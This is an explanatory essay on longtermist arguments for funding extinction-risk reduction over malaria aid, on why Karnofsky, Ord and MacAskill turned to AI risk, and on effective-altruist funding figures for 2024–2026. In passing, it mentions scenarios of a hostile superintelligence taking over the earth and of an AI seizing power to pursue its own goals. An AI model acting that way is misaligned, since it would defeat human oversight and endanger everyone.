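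They suggest that a set of measures costing up to $400 billion could cut the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. In a US population of about 340 million, cutting the risk of extinction by that much would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost.

The same programme looks less attractive to someone deciding where to donate. Spending $400 billion to save 8.2 million lives worldwide works out at about $49,000 a life, roughly ten times what GiveWell's charities need to save one. The programme could therefore be an excellent use of American taxes but a worse way to save living people than malaria nets. The case for it also depends on the same unmeasured quantity, although the government spending would still be justified if the estimate were wrong by a factor of eight.

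Shulman and Thornley chose this approach partly because they think the usual longtermist argument leads to a policy no democracy would accept. If the far future outweighs everything else, a government should reduce existential risk even when that requires extreme sacrifices from the people who elected it. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

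### If future generations count too

If future generations count, preventing extinction seems far more valuable than buying malaria nets. Pettigrew imagines a donation that has a 90% chance of saving ten children from malaria, each of whom would live another 70 years. That is worth 630 years of life in expectation. The same sum given to prevent extinction would lower the risk by one in a million billion. But on his figures, if humanity survives, people will live more than nine billion billion further years in total, so this reduction is worth about 9,000 years.

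This assumes that once humanity escapes the catastrophe in question, it survives for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens without that assumption. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the next *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of the future is

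*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% in each century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a donor removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself, plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

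*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century of value. If the donor can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, the donation is worth less when the risk is higher, because survival is worth *v*/*r*, which falls as *r* rises.

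This makes a large difference to Pettigrew's example. A century with 10 billion people contains 1,000 billion years of life. If the risk stays at 20% per century, survival is worth five such centuries. A one-in-a-million-billion chance of survival is then worth about two days of life, while the malaria donation is still worth 630 years.

Future generations still count in this model. Five centuries of human life is about 14 times the years remaining to everyone now alive. A donor who accepts all of Thorstad's assumptions can therefore settle for a correspondingly smaller cut in the risk than a donor who counts only people now alive, but cannot treat even the smallest cut as overwhelmingly important.

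### Will the risk fall later?

Thorstad tries several ways to recover the huge values. Assuming that each century is better than the last helps less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century at present value. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. In the original model, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century.

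What does restore them is the assumption that the risk will fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control it, but if it gets through the next few centuries it will be fairly safe. The value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk then depends on how long the danger lasts and how safe we are afterwards:

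| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this with a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have.

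Even 160*v* is far below the original estimate. In Pettigrew's example, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century would make the extinction donation worth about eight years of life. For the donation to be worth 9,000 years again, the later risk would have to be around one in ten million per century. But Pettigrew chose a very small effect for the donation, and someone who thinks the effect would be a thousand times larger would favour prevention again.

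Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that each country would rather let others pay for global safety. Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids, but a small colony on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the earth. Ord puts all natural existential risks this century, including asteroids, at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

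Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. That is probably the most important case for people who work on AI safety. If they are right that AI will either destroy us or make us safe, this century could matter as much as they think.

Longtermists also don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%. That possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 16*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk never changes. This is a good reply for anyone who maximises expected value, though nearly all the value comes from a future they think unlikely, and their gift will probably make no difference to whether people reach it.

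### Is extinction the only permanent loss?

Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars relies on the survivors of the smaller one repopulating the earth. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether they would. They accept that every good life counts equally, no matter when it occurs, and that most lives are still to come. But they object that standard economic models of fertility mostly do not predict that the population would recover.

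In one model, family size depends on social norms. If half of humanity died, the survivors would keep having families of the usual size, and the population would remain half what it would otherwise have been. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the value of children against the income they give up to raise them. A disaster that leaves factories standing makes labour scarce and raises wages, so time spent on children costs more, and a large enough disaster can shrink the population further. Only the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, clearly predicts a full recovery. But in that model, permanently expanding the supply of resources also permanently raises the population, so preventing extinction is not the only way to increase the population in the long run.

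Their most general result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion, such as a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the factories. In models where fertility depends on income and wealth per person, such a disaster changes neither, so the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population then stays at half the size it would otherwise have been, and the long-run loss per immediate death is as great as in extinction.

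If family size depends only on norms, saving 200,000 children with malaria nets makes every later generation about 0.0024% larger. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points adds the same expected number of future people. So counting future people multiplies the value of nets and of preventing extinction by the same amount, and $1 billion spent on prevention has to cut the risk by as much to match nets as it did when only living people counted.

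If incomes matter too, each child saved would need enough additional capital to keep capital per person from falling. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that this adds $40,000 to the $5,000 cost of saving a child with nets. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the size of the future, they calculate that $100 spent this way would add 275 billion future lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity. They warn readers not to take the number literally. When the future is assumed to be very large, almost any lasting change can easily look like the best thing to do.

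There are two good answers to them. First, the models describe a few generations, whereas the argument concerns millions of years. Over that time, families strongly inclined to have children might come to make up most of the population, which would then grow until it ran out of resources, as Malthus expected. Second, their comparison between risks assumes that governments already divide their safety spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. If governments badly neglect extinction risk, as longtermists think, the cheapest ways to reduce it may still be available.

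### What if the donor dislikes risk?

All of this ranks gifts by expected value, which Pettigrew rejects as a guide. His example is a birdwatcher who must choose between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems rational.

He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. He imagines a donor choosing between a fund that works for a long, happy future and one that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The first fund makes a long happy future slightly more likely, but it also raises the chance of a long miserable one by a third as much. He assumes that the misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore support the first fund.

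Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse donor should support a quiet end to humanity. The argument works for a donor about as risk-averse as a birdwatcher who would choose a guaranteed 35 species over an even chance of 100. Such a donor gives an increase in the chance of the worst future about 1.5 times the weight a risk-neutral donor would. An increase in the chance of the best future, which Pettigrew currently puts at one in a million, gets only about 0.0015 times the risk-neutral weight. Even a threefold advantage for happiness is too small to offset that gap in weighting.

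Pettigrew also argues that everyone should choose this way, including people who enjoy risk. He compares the donor to a mountain guide with eight people on one rope. Five want to press on and three want to turn back. If a fall would injure them all, he thinks the guide should turn back. He thinks we should likewise give extra weight to the cautious when we gamble on behalf of others, and most people are cautious.

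Few readers will accept that we ought to hasten human extinction, and Pettigrew himself finds the conclusion troubling. He considers one way to avoid it, which is to say that art and science make a happy future better without making a miserable one any worse, but finds this a little ad hoc. A better answer may be that he gives his donor too few options. Someone who fears a long miserable future could work to prevent it, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize permanent power, without wanting humanity to end.

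Risk aversion doesn't always count against preventing extinction either. Pettigrew notes that Buchak, using the same theory, concluded that we should prioritize averting extinction first, improving people's health today second, and trying to make a wonderful future more likely third. A risk-averse person worries most about the worst case, so their priorities depend largely on whether they think the worst case is extinction or survival in misery.

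### Do tiny chances add up to a claim?

The child in the pond has a claim to the passer-by's help. Expected value calculations leave out such claims, because they add up benefits regardless of who could complain about not receiving them. Many philosophers think there are limits to such adding, and that preventing mild headaches, for instance, would not justify leaving one person to die, however many headaches were prevented.

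Emma Curran uses this idea against longtermism in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), arguing that future people's claims are weak on either of two measures. The first is how much our action improves each person's prospects. A donation to reduce extinction risk improves each future person's prospects by a minute amount, so each has a very weak claim, and if weak claims do not add up, it makes no difference that there are trillions of them. The second is whether someone will end up saved. A large malaria programme will almost certainly save somebody, though nobody can predict whom, while a donation to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly save nobody.

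Her argument can give a reason to choose between two gifts that save the same number of people in expectation. At the break-even point, $1 billion of extinction prevention gives each of 8.2 billion living people a one-in-41,000 chance of escaping death. The same money spent on malaria medicine gives each of more than 100 million children about a one-in-500 chance. Someone who only adds up lives should be indifferent between the gifts, but someone who cares about the strength of each person's claim should choose the children, whose claims are about 80 times stronger.

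But the size of a claim depends on whose action we consider. If governments together could cut the risk by a full percentage point, everyone alive would gain a one-in-100 chance of being saved, which would give each of them a stronger claim than a child who might receive malaria medicine. A single donor's gift looks negligible only because it is a small part of that effort. Curran's objection is much stronger against giving priority to people in the far future than against protecting people alive now. It could also rule out sensible precautions, because many safety rules give a tiny benefit to each of a huge number of people.

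Gowers describes how such a claim might feel. He had avoided reading about AI risk because he was afraid of the responsibilities it might bring, just as he once avoided Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people told him it would make him a vegetarian. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. The grandson is a particular child in danger, much like the one in the pond, but the pond case also has a rescuer who knows what to do, and this one does not.

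### Where should a limited budget go?

Suppose a donor with $5,000 accepts that they ought to help prevent both malaria and human extinction. Singer's principle forbids them to spend the money on luxuries, but it doesn't determine which cause should get it, because either choice means giving up something that might be of comparable importance. The best precedent in Singer's essay is his reply to people who thought famine relief was futile. He argued that they should pay for population control instead. By the same reasoning, someone who believes that preventing extinction does more good than malaria nets should pay for work to prevent extinction.

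This argument works only for people willing to compare a near-certain rescue with a tiny chance of an enormous one. Others could reasonably think that near-certain rescues come first and that long shots should get only what is left over. Under Singer's strong principle, nothing would be left over, since there is always another child to save.

A donor who wants to do the most good should give the whole $5,000 to the better cause rather than divide it, because a sum that small hardly affects how much good the next dollar does in either. A foundation with billions has more reason to divide its money, because it can exhaust the best opportunities in each cause. A small donor might still divide theirs if they are unsure whether future people count morally, or if they don't want the value of their whole donation to depend on one guess about how much a dollar reduces the risk.

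Thorstad points out that his result makes the duty less strange. If the far future outweighed everything else, a utilitarian would have to neglect the poor for the sake of people who do not yet exist, which many find much harder to accept than Singer's original demand. That conflict mostly disappears if the risk is high and will stay high, and it may then be better to help people now.

The duties may also fall on different people. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost more than any charity could raise, but governments could pay for it out of taxes and justify it to their own citizens. If they did, another $5,000 from a private donor would add almost nothing to it and would probably do more good if spent on malaria nets. As long as governments do not pay, the donor might do better to support people trying to persuade them to fund it.

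## Why did early effective altruists turn from aid to extinction risk, and then to AI?

Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky all helped found organisations that sent money to very poor people, and later put much of their effort into preventing catastrophes, especially from AI. Karnofsky left the fullest record of his reasons, because he argued for years against giving money to an AI charity before he began funding such work himself.

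### Karnofsky's early doubts

In 2007, the year GiveWell started, Karnofsky met several people who thought advanced AI could be disastrous, as he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). One was Carl Shulman, who later made the cost-benefit case for government spending to prevent catastrophes. These people told Karnofsky about Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk and about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on how to give a very powerful AI system goals that match human values.

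Karnofsky accepted that such systems were possible and that their goals might not match ours. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, and he noticed that hardly any established AI researchers endorsed them. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to write them down. The institute's ambitions also put him off, since its staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI well ahead of everyone else.

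In GiveWell's short post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Nick Beckstead, who would write with Singer three years later, argued with him in the comments.

Karnofsky thought that giving to existential risk charities might be a mistake of the kind illustrated by "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest seems to oblige you to pay. Beckstead compared such giving to voting instead. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, but nobody would call voting a Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would cut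 it by one in a billion on average. Beckstead believed that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that reduction.

Beckstead valued a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk at 70 million lives, counting only people who already existed. By the same calculation, a cut of one in a billion would save only seven people in expectation, far fewer than the 100 or so that Matt Wage expected to save by giving to poverty charities. Beckstead was only trying to show that a donor could reasonably bet on reducing extinction risk, and his figures do not make that a better bet than malaria nets.

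Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed. He also complained that the arguments he heard for existential risk charities would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. Still, he said he definitely valued future generations, and he thought cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of money.

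### The 2012 critique

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He posted the critique on 11 May 2012 on Less Wrong, a forum where many of the charity's supporters wrote.

The institute hoped to develop a theory for giving an AI system safe goals. Karnofsky imagined that it had succeeded by its own standards, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the system on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that by the institute's own account even a small error could be catastrophic.

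Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and worried that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to think about agents. Some of its supporters told him that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too.

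Karnofsky's other complaints were about how the institute was run, and he concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than giving. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Although Karnofsky rejected the institute and its theory in 2012, he wrote that reducing existential risk was a fairly promising area for philanthropy and that he planned to investigate it further.

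### What changed his mind about AI

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described himself as an advocate of work on AI risk. He had changed his mind mainly about the experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to the institute, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

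In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the institute, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. In early 2015, reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

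He had technical reasons too. Researchers were making rapid progress with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to see how either reached its conclusions. He had also read about the history of philanthropy and found donors who had achieved a great deal through careful reasoning, without the regular feedback he had once thought essential. That made him more willing to fund work on extinction risk, where feedback is bound to be poor.

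Karnofsky lost his main reason for doubt when he learned that the experts had no rebuttal, but this did not show that the danger was real. He also thought his new social circle had influenced him, though only slightly. By 2016 he was sharing a house with Beckstead. He may not be the best judge of how much these people influenced him, but he had known some of them since 2007 and had resisted their arguments for years.

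These reasons all concern changes in Karnofsky's beliefs about AI and about whose judgement to trust. He had already accepted the moral importance of future people by 2010.

In 2021 he set out his own case in a series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century". He argued that AI might soon automate most scientific research and compress centuries of technological change into a few years or decades. The choices people made in the meantime could shape the very long-term future. He put the chance of AI that transformative at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. According to Coefficient Giving, he left the organisation in April 2024.

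### Ord and MacAskill

Ord was close to the extinction argument from the start. Derek Parfit co-supervised his doctorate, and Ord went on to work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* while Ord was writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

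In the interview, Ord argued that humanity had entered a new period about 70 years earlier, when nuclear weapons first gave it the power to destroy itself. Its power had since grown much faster than its wisdom, and he thought it could survive only so many centuries like that. He considered the well-being of future generations the strongest reason to care, but offered several others for people with different moral views:

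- Most of humanity's greatest works of art and science may still be to come.
- Each generation inherits a civilisation from the ones before and owes it to them to pass it on, an idea he took from the 18th-century politician Edmund Burke.
- Gambling a billion years of civilisation on the gains of one century is reckless, like risking your whole life for the sake of one minute.
- Humans may be the only beings anywhere who can understand the universe.

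None of these arguments counts against malaria nets. Ord still believed in aid, but he had come to think that something else mattered more. His other arguments also make his position less dependent on the total view than the 2013 essay was, though they don't establish how much a donor should give up for the future. For example, a donor can agree with Burke about what generations owe each other and still think a dying child comes first.

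MacAskill's books show a similar change of emphasis. *Doing Good Better* (2015) drew heavily on global poverty, while *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended longtermism. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk asked him to explain the shift, and MacAskill gave two separate arguments for working on catastrophic risks. The first was that catastrophes are likely enough, and other people do so little about them, that the work could greatly benefit people alive today. The second was that a catastrophe from which humanity never recovered would also harm every later generation. He still supported aid, and in the same interview he defended Singer's argument and recommended GiveWell to listeners.

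### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To choose between causes, effective altruists commonly ask how large a problem is, how few resources already go to it, and how much progress more work would buy. Open Philanthropy called the first of these "importance". The test can be written as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar).

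The three terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves the good done by one more dollar.

How neglected a problem is can greatly affect how much good a donation does. MacAskill told Mounk that climate philanthropy is about $10 billion a year, and that philanthropy focused on AI is perhaps a thirtieth to a hundredth of that. Another $1 million would therefore increase climate giving by 0.01%, but AI giving by between 0.3% and 1%. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, the money would do 30 to 100 times as much good in AI.

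Asteroid risk is tractable, which is why Singer found it easier to think about than AI in 2015. But asteroids pose only a one-in-a-million risk this century, and governments already track most of the large ones. Engineered pandemics look much more likely, and there are practical ways to reduce the risk. MacAskill, who dates the movement's work on pandemics to about 2014, mentions stockpiling masks, testing waste water for new diseases, and installing lamps that kill germs in the air. These measures would also help against ordinary colds. He is dismayed that governments have done so little of this since Covid.

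AI is the hardest of the three to assess. Effective altruists who favour it usually rely on its scale and neglectedness, because its tractability is so uncertain. Neglectedness is also ambiguous, since people may ignore a problem because it isn't real or because nothing useful can be done. Karnofsky interpreted the lack of expert interest that way until about 2013. He then decided that the experts had not looked closely, and came to see their lack of interest as a reason to fund the work. By 2015 he worried instead that Bostrom's book and a large gift from Elon Musk had attracted so much attention that the field no longer needed him. After a year of investigation he judged AI an outstanding opportunity, along with farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics.

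### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated how likely each of the main risks was to cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. He returned to four of them in a talk on 4 February 2024, published as *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Risk | Estimate in 2020 | Change by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed (all pandemics) |
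| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 | |
| All natural risks, including asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

On these figures, AI accounts for about half of the total risk and is around 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. Even if a dollar could remove a thousand times as large a share of the asteroid risk as of the AI risk, spending it on AI would still reduce the total risk far more.

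The comparison between AI and engineered pandemics is much less secure. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and an error of that size in either estimate could make the two risks equal. Soon after *The Precipice* appeared, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questioned whether anyone could know such numbers even that precisely. The post also questions what the AI figure covers. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes power to pursue its own goals, but he mentions other dangers, such as people misusing powerful AI or gradually handing over control. If his one in ten excludes those dangers, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

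In 2024 Ord gave no new risk estimates, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had changed much. He thought climate change had become less dangerous because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions and scientists had become more confident that carbon dioxide would not cause the most extreme warming. In his view, nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of the last American–Russian arms treaty, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the field's funding. On pandemics, he weighed the very fast development of vaccines during Covid against the failure to prepare for the next pandemic.

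Ord welcomed governments' new interest in AI but worried about the race between large technology companies. He also thought the leading systems had become less like the ones he had feared. In 2020 he had mainly been thinking about agents trained to win games. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which had learned a great deal about human values from their training text and were not agents in themselves. This was close to what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2012. But Ord expected people to turn language models into agents, and companies have since done so.

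### Did concern about AI grow out of aid?

On one account, which Mounk gives in his interview with MacAskill, effective altruists extended Singer's concern from distant people to future people. Mounk says that philosophers, beginning with Parfit, applied Singer's pond example across time, so that we have the same duty to a girl who will drown in 3,000 years as to one who is drowning now. A concern with preventing extinction seems to follow easily from this view.

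On another account, a separate group was already working on AI and later joined the people who cared about aid. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes several waves in the study of existential risk. The first came in the early 2000s from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The second followed the growth of effective altruism after 2009 and was based on longtermism. Beard and Torres warn that these waves were not separate social groups and that many scholars moved between them.

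Gleiberman (2023) goes much further in *Effective Altruism*, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists realised around 2000 that their enthusiasm for radical technology was putting people off, so they presented their aims as humanitarian. She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes recommended stressing safety and fairness. The same year, the Singularity Institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It was then promising that superhuman AI would solve problems such as hunger and disease.

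The dates suggest that concern about AI did not begin with aid donors who followed Singer's argument to its conclusion. The institute was making that appeal five years before GiveWell existed. Bostrom published his argument about existential risk in 2003, and his Oxford institute opened in 2005, four years before Giving What We Can.

Karnofsky's memories also suggest that two groups merged. When he met the people worried about AI in 2007, he didn't think of altruism as their main interest. Less Wrong, where many of them wrote, was mostly about how to reason well, and he recalled little there about charity before 2010, when it held a contest for the best article on efficient giving. In a 2016 account, he used "the effective altruism community" to mean this group, leaving out Singer and the people who had come to Karnofsky as GiveWell donors. The two groups evidently influenced each other,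 because people interested in AI took up effective giving around the same time as some aid donors took up AI.

Gleiberman's charge of a Trojan horse is harder to support, because it implies that someone hid the real aim. The institute's supporters argued for that aim openly, and for years GiveWell publicly turned them down. She also says that effective altruism's founders came from the online circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That is partly true of Ord, who published a paper with Bostrom in 2006, three years before he founded Giving What We Can, but not of Karnofsky, who came from a hedge fund and kept his distance from that circle. Her strongest point is that the justification changed while the practical goals hardly did. But people can sincerely keep an old goal because they have found a better argument for it.

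Singer's argument probably helps to explain why the two groups could merge. A donor who already believes that distance doesn't matter, and that saving more people is better than saving fewer, has accepted much of the basis for Bostrom's argument, while someone who gives to a local hospital out of loyalty has little reason to listen to it. Beckstead belonged to both groups. The 2013 essay combined their ideas, but its view of extinction came from Parfit and Bostrom rather than from Singer's work on famine.

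### Arguing from people alive today

In 2017 effective altruists usually defended work on AI by appealing to the far future. Wiblin, then director of research at the careers service 80,000 Hours, told listeners that much of its advice would make little sense without Ord's arguments about future generations. MacAskill now begins his case with people alive today. He told Mounk that reducing catastrophic risks might help them about as much as bed nets do, though he conceded that the evidence was much less certain.

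Beckstead used a version of this argument in 2010, but the danger now seems much closer. In 2012, Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's views and gave a range of 20 to 100 years for the arrival of AI far more intelligent than humans. MacAskill told Mounk that forecasters with good track records expected AI to match or exceed humans at essentially all mental work in the early 2030s. If AI were going to kill everyone in 100 years, almost all of its victims would be people not yet born, and a donor would need to care about future people to make it a priority. But most of the people who would die if it happened in ten years are already alive, so someone who holds a person-affecting view, or who doubts that we can predict the far future, can still put AI first.

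But counting only people alive today changes how the risks compare. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000, partly because scientists know of no way a war with present arsenals would kill everyone. If only the living count, a war that killed a billion people would be about an eighth as bad as extinction, and much more likely. A longtermist would see a far larger gap between the two, provided that civilisation recovered from the war. MacAskill still ranks AI first, followed by pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but a donor who did not count future generations might reasonably put nuclear war higher.

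The danger to living people may be reason enough to work on AI, but MacAskill has not given up longtermism, and he still considers the long-term future when he decides which AI problems matter most. In an interview recorded on 6 February 2026, he told Wiblin that effective altruists should not treat their movement as a "legacy project" and turn to AI safety alone. He thinks AI raises other neglected problems, such as whether a small group could use it to seize power, whether AI systems might have rights, and what character companies should give them. A dictator armed with AI would endanger people alive today, but MacAskill also opposes concentrated power because he doubts that any single ruler would have the right moral views or lead humanity to anything close to the best possible future. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society that has not settled on an ideal but is in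 a good position to work towards one.

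## How far have money and people moved from global health to AI safety?

In early 2026 MacAskill advised effective altruists not to turn to AI safety alone, which roughly matched how their donors were giving. In 2025 about half of the movement's money still went to global health, and about a quarter went to AI safety. That balance is changing fast, mainly because Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

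### Giving by cause

Staff at Giving What We Can estimate each year how much money passes through organisations that try to direct donations to where they do the most good. They count "money moved", which means donations that reach a charity or fund that an evaluator has recommended or supported. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2024 memo)*, the total grew from about $430 million in 2020 to $1.05 billion in 2023. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, put it at about $1.2 billion for 2024. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, put it at about $2 billion for 2025. Both of the later reports estimate the share that went to each cause, and multiplying those shares by the totals gives these sums:

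| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $600 million (50%) | $1 billion (50%) |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | $240 million (20%) | $600 million (30%) |
| "Meta" charities | $120 million (10%) | No separate figure |
| Animal welfare | $85 million (7%) | $200 million (10%) |
| Climate change | $70 million (6%) | $100 million (5%) |

These are rough figures. The shares are round numbers, and Moore used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help sort the 2025 money by cause.

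Global health kept its share of funding and received about $400 million more. Funding for catastrophic risks grew by almost as much from a far smaller base, but part of that increase may come from a change in the categories. The 2025 estimate has no category for "meta" charities, which raise money for other charities or train people to do direct work. Some of these groups train AI safety researchers, so their money may now count under catastrophic risks.

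Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists separately the sums it has committed to AI and to biosecurity, which is work to prevent or contain dangerous pandemics. In total, Coefficient gave about $650 million in 2024, by Moore and Hoeijmakers's estimate, and more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its 2026 total comes from Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), and GiveWell's forecast for that year comes from GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

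| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: committed to AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient: committed to biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Coefficient: total giving | $650 million | Over $1 billion | $2 billion expected |
| GiveWell: raised | $415 million | $616 million | |
| GiveWell: directed to programmes | $397 million | $427 million | About $1 billion expected |

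GiveWell's figures include money from Coefficient, so adding the rows together would count some of it twice.

Coefficient commits about 85% of its funding for these two risks to AI. If the same proportion holds for other funders, AI safety received about $500 million of the $600 million that went to catastrophic risks in 2025. The 2025 entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, which compiles best guesses from public information, add up to a similar figure of about $550 million, of which $400 million came from Coefficient.

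A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient recently committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI safety groups will therefore spend much of the $1 billion after 2026. GiveWell, by contrast, raised $189 million more in 2025 than it directed to programmes.

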